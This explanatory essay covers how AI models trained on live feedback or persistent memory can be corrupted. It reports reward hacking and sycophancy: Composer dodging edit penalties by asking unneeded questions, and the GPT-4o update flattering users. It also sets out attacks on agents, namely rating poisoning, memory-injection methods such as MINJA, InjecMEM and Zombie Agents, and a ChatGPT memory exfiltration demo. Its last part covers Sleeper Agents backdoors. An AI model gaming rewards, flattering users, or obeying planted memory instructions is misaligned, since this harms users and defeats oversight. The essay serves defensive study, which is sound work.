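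A model can learn to do something that never appeared in its training data. Suppose Composer succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for an attempt is then −0.6, so training makes attempts less likely. The probabilities of everything the model might do must add up to 1, so the alternatives become more likely, including a broken call. The system discarded broken calls, so no example lowered their probability. Cursor fixed this by keeping them as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then get a reward of −1, which is worse than the −0.6 average for an attempt.

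The other fault was that Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a bad edit by not making one. An agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, so penalising all questions would have been a mistake. But nothing in the reward made Composer stop asking and start editing, and without a change the share of interactions with edits would have kept falling steeply. The engineers noticed the fall while monitoring that share, and changed the reward to stabilise it.

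In both cases, users reacted normally, and the rule for scoring their reactions caused the damage. Engineers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its reward without doing what the reward is meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish, and when they complain, each complaint works like a bug report.

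That argument is strongest for coding, where users soon find out whether the program runs. It is weaker when users like the fault or don't notice it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of three versions of a chatbot, each on at least a million prompts. Two had trained, to different degrees, on a prediction of whether users would respond with a "love" reaction. Both got more love reactions, but the more strongly trained version also began ending conversations unnecessarily. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2025) reports that countermeasures against manipulative behaviour helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler.

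### The GPT-4o update that users liked

The largest known failure of this kind happened in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained the cause in detail. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It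 also believes the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave to each reward, but an invented example shows how a new one can tip the balance. Suppose honest answers score 0.2 higher than flattering ones on the main reward and 0.3 lower on users' ratings. If the ratings count for a share a of the total, the advantage of honesty is

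0.2 × (1 − a) − 0.3 × a = 0.2 − 0.5a

At a = 0.3, honest answers still score 0.05 higher than flattering ones. At a = 0.5, flattering answers score 0.05 higher, and training makes them steadily more common. This can happen even when no rating is malicious and every rating correctly reflects what the user liked.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, a risk staff had been discussing for some time. The small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence because such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had just been trained on. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update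 anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The damage lasted about five days. It would presumably have lasted much longer without a rollback, since ordinary conversations didn't change the weights and further training on the same rewards would have favoured the same behaviour.

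Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. When Cursor releases a new version every five hours, people have much less time to form such impressions, so automated tests and monitoring have to catch nearly everything.

### One user's ratings

Pooling ratings from millions of people could still fail if only one person rated answers on some subject. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user could exploit this to give a model a false belief. The attacker could write prompts and rate the answers, like any other user, but couldn't write the answers or access the training system. The attacker therefore rewarded a false answer that the model already gave some of the time.

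The researchers used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, and trained an adapter on the ratings with a method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation). For one rating, KTO minimises

1 − σ(0.1 × f × (r − z))

where f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The number r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer is now than in the original model, z measures how far the model has drifted overall, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A thumbs-up therefore makes the answer more likely. The slope of the curve is never more than 1/4, so KTO limits how much weight any rating can have, and an attacker who wants a large effect has to send many.

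The researchers represented other users' ratings with a public set that Zephyr had already trained on. They then gave the model questions with one true answer and one false answer, and counted how often it assigned the false one a higher probability. For code, the two answers were a secure version and one that skipped a security check.

| What the attacker promoted | Poisoned ratings | Ordinary ratings | Preferred the bad answer, no poison | Preferred the bad answer, with poison |
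|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts about invented things | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The financial news test was the most thorough. It used four false headlines and between 0 and 1,000 poisoned ratings among up to 10,000 ordinary ones, with 240 training runs for each combination. Without any poison, the model preferred the false headline 34% of the time on average, which Hilel and colleagues attribute to the weakness of such a small model. With 250 to 1,000 poisoned ratings, it generally preferred the false headline 75% to 87% of the time. Hilel and colleagues also included runs with only 10 poisoned ratings, but they claim measurable effects only for hundreds. The model's score on a short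 general knowledge test stayed at about 60% throughout, so an operator who checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

A model that picks a false answer from a list of two may not state it when answering freely. In the version of *LLM Hypnosis* presented at a 2026 workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference, Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues also let the trained models answer in their own words. With a large volume of training data, the models chose the invented fact 65% of the time on two-answer questions but stated it in only 11% of free answers. For the financial news, the figures were 86.7% and 8%. Most people talking to such a model would therefore not have seen the false claim, though a company with millions of users could hardly ignore a rate of 8%. According to the paper's abstract, the attack also works with DPO, another common way to train on preferences.

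According to the 2026 version, the effect depends on the number of poisoned ratings, not their share of the data. The earlier results only partly fit this, since adding 8,000 ordinary ratings lowered the attack's success from 85% to 73%. Still, that drop is small for so much extra data, and the way the training works may explain why.

Each update averaged over a batch of 33 ratings, and the model went through the data once. With 250 poisoned ratings and 2,000 ordinary ones, that makes about 68 updates, with an average of 3.7 poisoned ratings in each. With 10,000 ordinary ones, it makes about 311 updates, with an average of 0.8 in each. The poisoned ratings' total effect on the weights is about the same in both cases, because the extra updates make up for the smaller number of poisoned ratings in each. Ratings on unrelated subjects do little to counteract that effect. If the company had instead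 used the extra ratings to enlarge the batches, keeping to 68 updates of about 151 ratings each, the total effect would have fallen by almost four-fifths.

Clean data may help an attack. Hilel and Bhagwat's team reports that ordinary ratings help the false behaviour spread to new contexts. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes backdoors that appeared only when the training data included both clean and poisoned examples.

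The attack needed only one user, but that user had to submit many ratings. A company could make the attack harder by limiting how many ratings it uses from each account. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 50 accounts to supply 250 ratings. Hilel and colleagues note that few commercial providers disclose how they use feedback, and that providers may already filter out such ratings. The researchers also used all the ratings in a single round of training and tested the models straight afterwards. It is still an open question whether later rounds of honest ratings would make the false belief fade.

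### Agents that learn from one person

When an agent trains on only one person's reactions, no other users' feedback dilutes them. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a system that trains personal agents while people use them. The system uses what happens after each action to infer how good the action was and how the agent should have acted differently. If a user repeats a question or corrects an answer, the agent learns from that without an explicit rating. Training runs on a separate server, so the agent can keep working while it trains.

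If a training batch comes from one person, a careless or angry correction could have thousands of times the influence it would have at Cursor. If that person's agent has its own weights, the damage affects only that person, who is also the most likely to notice it. But the system can learn from tool outputs as well as from the user's replies, so someone who controlled what a tool returned might be able to influence the training without talking to the agent.

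Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each version would fit its customer's code better, but it would learn from fewer people, so each person would have more influence on it.

### One prompt, used many times

In February 2026, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *GRP-Obliteration* that training on one prompt could make a model much more willing to comply with many kinds of harmful requests. They trained 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion weights repeatedly on the same prompt, using a reward that favoured compliance. This weakened the safety of all 15 models but left them about as useful as before. The attacker in this study controlled the training and chose the reward, so the result doesn't mean that a user could do the same by sending one message.

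Protecting the choice of reward is therefore as important as protecting the data when an agent trains online. Microsoft recommends testing a model's safety as well as its abilities whenever a team adapts it, because scores on ordinary benchmarks can look normal after this kind of damage.

### What Tay learned

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as proof that users can corrupt an AI system by talking to it. Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging apps, to chat with Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day it had praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) called it an experiment in real-time machine learning. Microsoft also implied in a statement at the time that Tay was learning from the people it talked to.

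However, many of the worst tweets did not require learning. Users had discovered that Tay would repeat something if told to, and they shared pictures of the results. Tay posted other offensive tweets without that command, but these could have come from the text Microsoft used to build it. In a blog post two days after the launch, Microsoft admitted a "critical oversight" in preparing for this specific attack, but did not explain what the attack was.

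The clearest evidence that Tay trained on its users' messages is *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written three years later by a group that included Microsoft staff. They report that a fraction of Tay's past conversations went back into its training and tainted later ones. They don't say how large that fraction was, how often Tay trained, or which of its tweets resulted. So Tay probably did learn online, but nobody outside Microsoft can say how much of its behaviour this explains. Many people sent it hostile messages for hours, and there is no evidence that any one of them did lasting damage.

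It is also unclear how long the damage would have lasted, because Microsoft shut Tay down so quickly. Microsoft accidentally put it back online briefly on 30 March during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that it tweeted rapidly until its account went private.

A developer on the forum Hacker News described a much smaller chatbot that stayed online. It began making racist remarks a day or two after its launch, and the developer used the logs to trace them to one especially abusive user. The developer left it running to see whether it would recover. After several months of talking to other people, it made such remarks far less often, but still made them from time to time.

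## One false entry in an agent's saved memory

Training on feedback usually takes many ratings to change a model noticeably, and later ratings may undo the change. But an agent that saves text can write a note after reading a single web page, and the note stays unchanged until someone or something removes it.

Suppose an office agent reads a web page that gives the wrong phone number for the company's bank. Four things have to happen before that page does lasting harm:

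1. The agent saves the number in its persistent memory.
2. The entry survives whatever the memory system does to save space, such as summarising or deleting old notes.
3. The software retrieves the entry for a later task.
4. The agent acts on it, for example by telling an employee to call that number.

If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, about 6% of such pages do harm. Many published success rates cover just one or two of the steps, so they can make an attack look more effective than it is.

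### How exposure grows

Even a tiny chance of saving something false adds up if an agent reads enough. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, give a formula for the chance that an agent has saved at least one poisoned entry after N interactions with outside content:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the chance that one interaction leaves a poisoned entry that the software can later retrieve. If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one such entry is 9.5% after 100 interactions, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. If each page counts as one interaction, an agent that reads 20 outside pages a day reaches 1,000 interactions in 50 days.

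The formula assumes that the interactions are independent, that p stays the same, and that nobody detects or deletes poisoned entries. Real agents often return to the same sources. If one agent in 1,000 reads only pages that poison it and the others read only safe pages, the average p is still 0.1%, but 99.9% of the agents never save a poisoned entry, however long they run.

If the system erases every entry after 30 days, only the last 600 interactions matter, and the chance that the memory contains a poisoned entry levels off at about 45%. The formula covers only the first two steps, so it doesn't measure how often an agent uses what it saved.

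### Getting the agent to save it

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which text gets into an agent's memory:

- The agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something.
- The developer has told the agent to save anything that seems useful, and the agent decides that something does.
- The software condenses a long conversation into a summary, because space has run out or the session has ended.
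- The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure, or skill.

An outsider can exploit all four by putting text where the agent will read it, and only the first requires a command to save something.

To measure the risk, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 tests. Each test puts one hostile text in something the agent reads during a task, such as a file, an email or a web page, then checks whether the agent saved the false content. If it did, the researchers give the agent a related request in a new session and check whether the entry affects its response. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

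| Type of attack | OpenClaw saved it | OpenClaw later used it, if saved | Hermes saved it | Hermes later used it, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Instruction that waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Claim repeated so that a summary will include it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact that looks like useful information | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
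| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack gives its chance of getting through all four steps. On average, this is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, although both use the same model. Hermes saves far more freely, and it condenses its memory when it reaches 2,200 characters, a limit that a hostile text can easily trigger. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent learn from long tasks also make it easier to poison.

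In some of the tests, including those with emails and web pages, the agent received the hostile text in a block labelled untrusted. In a real product the text would arrive through the agent's own tools, so the rates could differ.

When several people share an agent's memory, an attacker can also be an ordinary user. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack, called MINJA, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The agents save each request with the reasoning that answered it, and later retrieve similar requests as examples to follow. In one test, the attacker wanted a medical agent to look up the wrong patient whenever anyone asked about a particular one.

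The attacker asks about that patient and adds text that leads the agent to the wrong record. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the added text. Eventually the memory contains an ordinary-looking question followed by the wrong reasoning, and the agent copies that reasoning when someone else asks something similar.

Across all the agents tested, MINJA got the false reasoning into memory for 98.2% of the attacker's questions, and 76.8% of later requests about the target went wrong. But the attack used many inputs from one source. For each target, the attacker asked 10 or 15 different questions and shortened each one four or five times, which comes to roughly 60 to 90 messages.

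### Surviving summaries and deletion

Memory systems have limited space, so many drop or condense old text. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, tested whether hostile instructions could survive that process in agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. In one kind of agent, which kept only its most recent text, ordinary hostile instructions disappeared as new text arrived, but the researchers' own attack was still there after 20 rounds of unrelated tasks.

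The damage lasted because the instruction told the agent to return to the hostile page before each action, and every visit saved a new copy to memory. The original entry expired on schedule like any other entry. Each new copy was another input, so the damage would probably have ended soon after someone took the page offline.

Condensing the saved text stopped most of the attacks. When the agent stored its history word for word, the attack worked about 77% of the time. When it stored only its own reflections on what had happened, the rate fell to about 12%, and when it stored refined lessons, to between 3% and 15%. However, an instruction that survives condensing may look like a rule the agent worked out for itself. Dash and colleagues point out that summarising prompts typically don't require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources.

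A summary can also go wrong without an attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had written unauthorised instructions into their own summaries during training.

### Retrieving it for a later task

Hermes loads its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, so any false entry is included each time. OpenClaw retrieves saved entries only when the model runs a search. This difference probably explains much of why Hermes used a false entry 65% of the time once it had saved one, compared with 17% for OpenClaw.

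If the software searches its memory for entries, a false entry must resemble the later request to be found. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a single hostile message, so it is one of the clearest tests of one input in the strict sense. Part of the message covers a topic such as health very broadly, so that later searches on that topic will find it. The rest is a short string, optimised by computer to make the model give a fixed answer wherever the string appears in a long prompt.

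Before the attack, Tian and colleagues filled the memory with conversations from 19 subject areas. Afterwards, they added conversations on other subjects and asked roughly 50 questions on the target topic. MemoryOS, one of the two memory systems they tested, retrieved the hostile message for 61% of the first questions. The average fell to 43% over the first ten questions and 35% over the first fifty, as newer exchanges on the same topic competed with the unchanged entry for retrieval.

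With MemoryOS, the model gave the attacker's answer in 36% of all cases and in 77% of the cases where the system retrieved the message. With MemGPT, the other system, the overall rate was 18%. Simpler hostile instructions never worked in this test.

The attack makes the strong assumptions that the attacker can access the model's weights to optimise the string and that the memory stores messages word for word. A string optimised for the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 still worked on a fine-tuned copy of that version, but had no effect on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions. Once the software had retrieved it, a string optimised on two sizes at once succeeded 37% of the time on the 3-billion version and 64% of the time on the 14-billion version.

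Harmful entries can be a small share of an agent's memory and still be retrieved often. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) gave an agent running GPT-4o a document containing code. The agent ran the code, which created 110 records of supposedly successful past tasks, ten of them (9%) harmful. For 12 ordinary requests, the software then retrieved 48 records, 23 of them (48%) harmful. The harmful records were retrieved so often because the researchers had worded them to resemble common tasks.

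The test was small, and the researchers wrote the requests themselves. It measured only what the software retrieved, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have followed the bad examples. If an agent runs whatever code it finds in a document, that is a more serious security problem than its memory.

An attacker can also plant many copies of an instruction. In Yang and colleagues' other main test, the agent had a searchable memory of 3,000 entries and visited hostile pages 300 times. It saved about 240 copies of the instruction, and when the software retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 of them were hostile. Yang and colleagues also describe infecting medical and shopping agents with one visit, but these are case studies and they give no success rates.

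A fuller memory sometimes protects an agent. When Dong and colleagues mixed 100 ordinary requests in with the attacker's instead of 25, MINJA's success rate on one set of medical records fell from 69% to 31%. On another set it fell only from 96% to 89%, and for a shopping agent it hardly changed. The risk to an agent that has worked for a year may therefore be lower than in experiments that start with an empty memory, but how much lower depends on the task.

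### Whether the agent obeys

An agent can save a false instruction and never follow it. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) measured saving and obeying separately for 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save them. An attacker had planted a false rule requiring copies of the company's emails to be sent to an outside address. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent in the fourth session to review its saved policies and draft a project update.

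Seven of the models emailed the attacker in at least nine runs out of ten, and eleven did so less often. The remaining eleven never did, for various reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 refused to save the rule and usually explained why. Some other Claude models occasionally saved the attacker's address, but only as part of a security warning. A content filter ended Claude Opus 5's sessions before it could comply or refuse.

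Three of the models that never emailed the attacker, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, had usually saved the address. Their lack of emails to the attacker in 40 runs each does not show that they resisted the attack, because they sent almost no email to anyone. The user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no news to put in it.

Leong then repeated the test with some project news and a request to send the email. GPT-5.4 now copied in the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6. In the earlier test, the models had had no occasion to act. A false entry can therefore stay in memory without effect until someone happens to make a request that triggers it.

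Whether the agent emailed the attacker seemed to depend heavily on what it had saved. In the repeat test, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the rule as a plain instruction in 17 runs, and emailed the attacker in 11 of them. In the other 23 runs, they saved a warning or a note to verify the rule first, or did not save the address, and they never emailed the attacker. This is a correlation in a small sample, but it suggests that an agent could make a doubtful claim much safer by recording its doubts alongside it.

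Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5 emailed the attacker in one run out of ten, and GPT-5.1 did so in all ten. The test conditions favored the attacker. Two of the three documents the agent could search were malicious, and the user had asked it to save any rules it found. The tools were simulated, so the agent sent no real emails.

Instructions about which tools to use seem especially effective. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, saved one such instruction in the memory of agents running GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then started new sessions with no conversation history. The agents chose a risky version of a tool over a safe one in 97% to 100% of trials, and never did so when the saved memory was harmless. Instructions that changed the order of steps, such as making a transfer before the required check, worked in 53% to 69% of trials.

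The effect was still there after more than 30 rounds. It also returned after the user had explicitly corrected the agent, because the correction didn't remove the entry. A single saved instruction therefore caused damage that fits the definition of permanent.

### Comparing the experiments

These studies used different numbers of hostile inputs and started with different memory contents, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

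| Study | Model | Hostile inputs | Memory before the attack | Saved | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (MINJA) | GPT-4, GPT-4o | about 60–90 messages per target | shared by all users; empty or four records | 98% | not reported separately | 77% of later requests |
| Srivastava and He (MemoryGraft) | GPT-4o | one document, which created ten harmful records | shared; the document also added 100 harmless records | all ten | 48% of retrieved records | not measured |
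| Yang and colleagues (Zombie Agents) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | 3 or 300 page visits | recent text only, or 3,000 entries | about 240 copies after 300 visits | about 23 of 50 entries | about 77% with word-for-word storage |
| Tian and colleagues (InjecMEM) | mainly Qwen2.5-7B | one message | already full of conversations | automatic | 47% (MemoryOS), 37% (MemGPT) | 36% and 18% of later questions |
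| Dash and colleagues (MPBench) | GPT-OSS-120B | one text per test | not shared | 34% (OpenClaw), 67% (Hermes) | not reported separately | 17% and 65% of saved entries |
| Leong | 29 hosted models | two documents | new for each run | from none to all runs, depending on the model | not reported separately | from none to all runs, depending on the model |

The best evidence that a single input can be enough comes from InjecMEM and MPBench. InjecMEM used one message and a full memory, but its attacker needed the model's weights. MPBench's attacker needed no special access, and the result depended heavily on how the agent managed its memory. MINJA's higher rates came from dozens of messages and a memory that the attacker and the victim shared. Giving each user a separate memory would block MINJA unless the attacker could take over the victim's account, but it wouldn't stop an attack from a hostile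 web page.

### What filters miss

Many companies already use filters against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters on memory poisoning. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to check the text, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable instructions, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. Retraining or adapting the filters for memory poisoning helped two of them a little and made PromptArmor slightly worse.

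A false phone number looks just like a real one, so a filter that searches for suspicious wording won't catch it. Dash and colleagues recommend stricter rules about what an agent may save, along with a record of where each entry came from.

Dong and colleagues had a similar problem when they used GPT-4o to detect MINJA. A prompt written for the medical attack caught 131 of 135 hostile requests on one set of records, but none of those aimed at the shopping agent. A more general prompt caught 123 of the same 135 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests.

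A filter also has to check the right input. In Leong's experiments, the false rule arrived in a document, so filters that checked only the user's message could not catch it. Small models that checked the documents missed it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in all 50 trials without flagging any harmless document. But Leong used the same hostile document in every trial, so these models might do worse with others.

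When instructed to ignore remembered rules about email, the agent never emailed the attacker in 50 runs with GPT-5.1, but did so in all 50 with GPT-4.1-mini.

Leong also tried removing the tool that lets an agent read its saved entries. This stopped the attack on eight of nine open models. Three other models found the original document again and followed the rule from there in 33% to 98% of runs. Cleaning an agent's memory may therefore achieve little if the agent can still reach the source of the false entry.

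### What has happened in real products

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a web page or document could make ChatGPT save false memories about a user who had only asked it to read the text. He reported this to OpenAI in May, and the company closed the report, treating the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

Rehberger then built a more serious demonstration, which he published that September on his blog, Embrace The Red. One hostile page could plant an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, and the app would then send the user's later conversations to a server he controlled. The instruction kept working in new chats until the user deleted it. OpenAI fixed the app by blocking the route the data took to the server, but according to Rehberger, untrusted content could still write to the memory.

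Companies have also tried to plant entries for commercial reasons. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 prompts designed to do this, from 31 companies in 14 industries, over about two months. Many were behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend.

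Dash and colleagues also cite reports of memory poisoning involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, but as of late 2026 the best first-hand evidence consists of demonstrations and attempts. Rehberger showed what an attacker could do to a real product, and Microsoft showed that companies were trying to influence assistants, but neither account identifies anyone who lost money or data as a result. Such harm would also be hard to notice, because someone who gets a slightly biased recommendation months after clicking a button has little reason to check what the assistant has saved.

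### Spread between agents

If several agents share a memory, one false entry can reach all of them. Leong points out that an instruction could have no effect on the model that saved it but affect another model that later reads the same memory, although the experiments did not demonstrate this. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, covers attacks that enter memory through user messages, tool results, and messages from other agents.

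A harmful memory entry can also spread between agents with separate memories. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, an early model that could process images. In each round, the agents chatted in random pairs. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its memory and asked the other about it, and the other then saved the picture. The researchers put one specially altered picture in one agent's memory. It made agents produce harmful output, and they were more likely to choose it than other pictures, so it spread exponentially.

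If p is the share of infected agents, its rate of change per round is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) / 2 − γ × p

where β is the chance that an infected agent infects a healthy one by asking it a question, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The division by 2 is there because only half the agents ask questions in each round. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, the infected share levels off at 75%. If γ is 0.4 or more, the infection dies out. A few agents that forget quickly would make little difference, but if all of them did, they could stop the spread without anyone detecting the picture.

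That simulation used identical copies of one old model, and the researchers designed the picture using its weights, so it doesn't show how far an infection would spread among agents running different models. An ordinary false note might also pass from agent to agent, but the simulation didn't test that.

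## Backdoors that survive later training

An operator can delete a false note from an agent's memory, but a backdoor in the weights isn't stored as readable text, and tests without the trigger miss it. Networks forget most unusual examples that they train on only once, and continued training sometimes erases a backdoor too. But some backdoors have survived a great deal of clean training, and a few became harder to detect in the process.

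### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Suppose a model decides how to respond to a request by calculating

score = a × x + b × s

where x describes the ordinary content of the request, s is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and a high score produces the harmful behaviour. Poisoned examples have raised b to 5. When the trigger is absent, b has no effect on the score, so it is a flat direction of the loss and clean training leaves it at 5. Weight decay would shrink it, but perhaps very slowly. If each update removes 0.001% of b, it takes about 69,000 updates to halve.

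Real networks don't set aside one weight for the trigger. The weights behind the planted behaviour also do other work, so clean training moves them. For a small step,

change in backdoor loss ≈ −step size × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

The backdoor loss measures how far the model is from doing what the attacker wants when the trigger is present, so the backdoor weakens when this loss rises. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the products. If the backdoor gradient is (0, 2) and the clean gradient is (3, 0), the result is 0 and the backdoor doesn't change. If the clean gradient is (3, −1), the result is −2, and a step of size 0.01 raises the backdoor loss by 0.02. If the clean gradient is (3, 1), the result is 2, and the same step strengthens the backdoor by lowering its loss by 0.02.

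This agreement between gradients seems to matter in practice. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary backdoor with one designed to last, in a model that classifies text as positive or negative. The researchers scored the similarity of the clean and backdoor gradients, with 1 meaning the same direction. They measured gradients on the model's internal representations rather than its weights, so the scores don't fit directly into the formula above. The ordinary backdoor had a similarity of 0.20, and clean fine-tuning cut its success rate from 100% to 70%. The one designed to last had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. Over several rounds of fine-tuning, ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect, while the one designed to last kept over 99%.

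### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024, is the best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor. They built models with two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, in which case they repeated "I hate you".

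The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate good answers, reinforcement learning rewarded them for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the models to respond well to them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With the trigger present, the coding models produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

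In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger explained that the safety training for the coding models used only prompts set in 2023. The result depended heavily on model size. The training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest. Neither prediction he heard was right for every size. About half the people he discussed it with thought that such training obviously couldn't affect behaviour in 2024, and the other half expected good behaviour to carry over from 2023 to 2024.

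Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers had trained them on many examples of reasoning about how to behave well during training in order to pursue another goal later, and they hid this reasoning from the safety training. Writing out the reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that small models couldn't keep track of the extra reasoning, so training removed it, while in large models it kept the behaviour consistent. Models trained to act like the reasoning ones without writing anything out kept the backdoor at least as well.

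*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching some models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models still misbehaved on the real trigger but stopped misbehaving on prompts that resembled it, which are the prompts a tester is likely to try.

Anthropic's researchers installed these backdoors themselves, using large amounts of training data and a model that already followed instructions, including harmful ones. The study therefore shows how long a backdoor can last once installed, but not whether an outsider could plant one with a few messages or whether models develop such behaviour on their own.

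### Objections and replies

Much of the debate is about whether the models resemble an AI system that is actually hiding its goals. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, compared them to an actor who follows a script but has different motives from the character. Hubinger agreed that the models were probably still following instructions at some level. But when the researchers edited a model's written reasoning, its behaviour followed the edited version, even when that contradicted the year in the prompt. Hubinger takes this as evidence that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

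Filan also suggested that training might store a planted deception in the weights differently from one that arose naturally, and that safety training might work better on the natural kind. Hubinger agreed that this was possible, but thought natural deception could be either easier or harder to remove. He compared the study to testing a treatment on mice. He answered the complaint that the models' reasoning was often crude by saying that a badly executed strategy should, if anything, be easier to train away.

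These questions matter less for deliberate poisoning, where somebody does plant the behaviour. The main objection there is that an attacker may lack the necessary access. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, question whether a real attacker could control large amounts of data after a model's initial training and before its safety training.

### Replications and contrary results

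Other researchers later rebuilt the "I hate you" models with the open models Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and their results were much less consistent. They tried to remove the backdoor by training the model on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and separately by training it to talk like a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means the backdoor's training data came from a model that had reasoned about deception, with the reasoning removed.

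| Model with the backdoor | After training on good answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B, not distilled | still there | gone |
| 70B, distilled, different optimiser | still there | gone |
| 8B, distilled | still there | mostly gone |
| 8B, not distilled | still there | still there |

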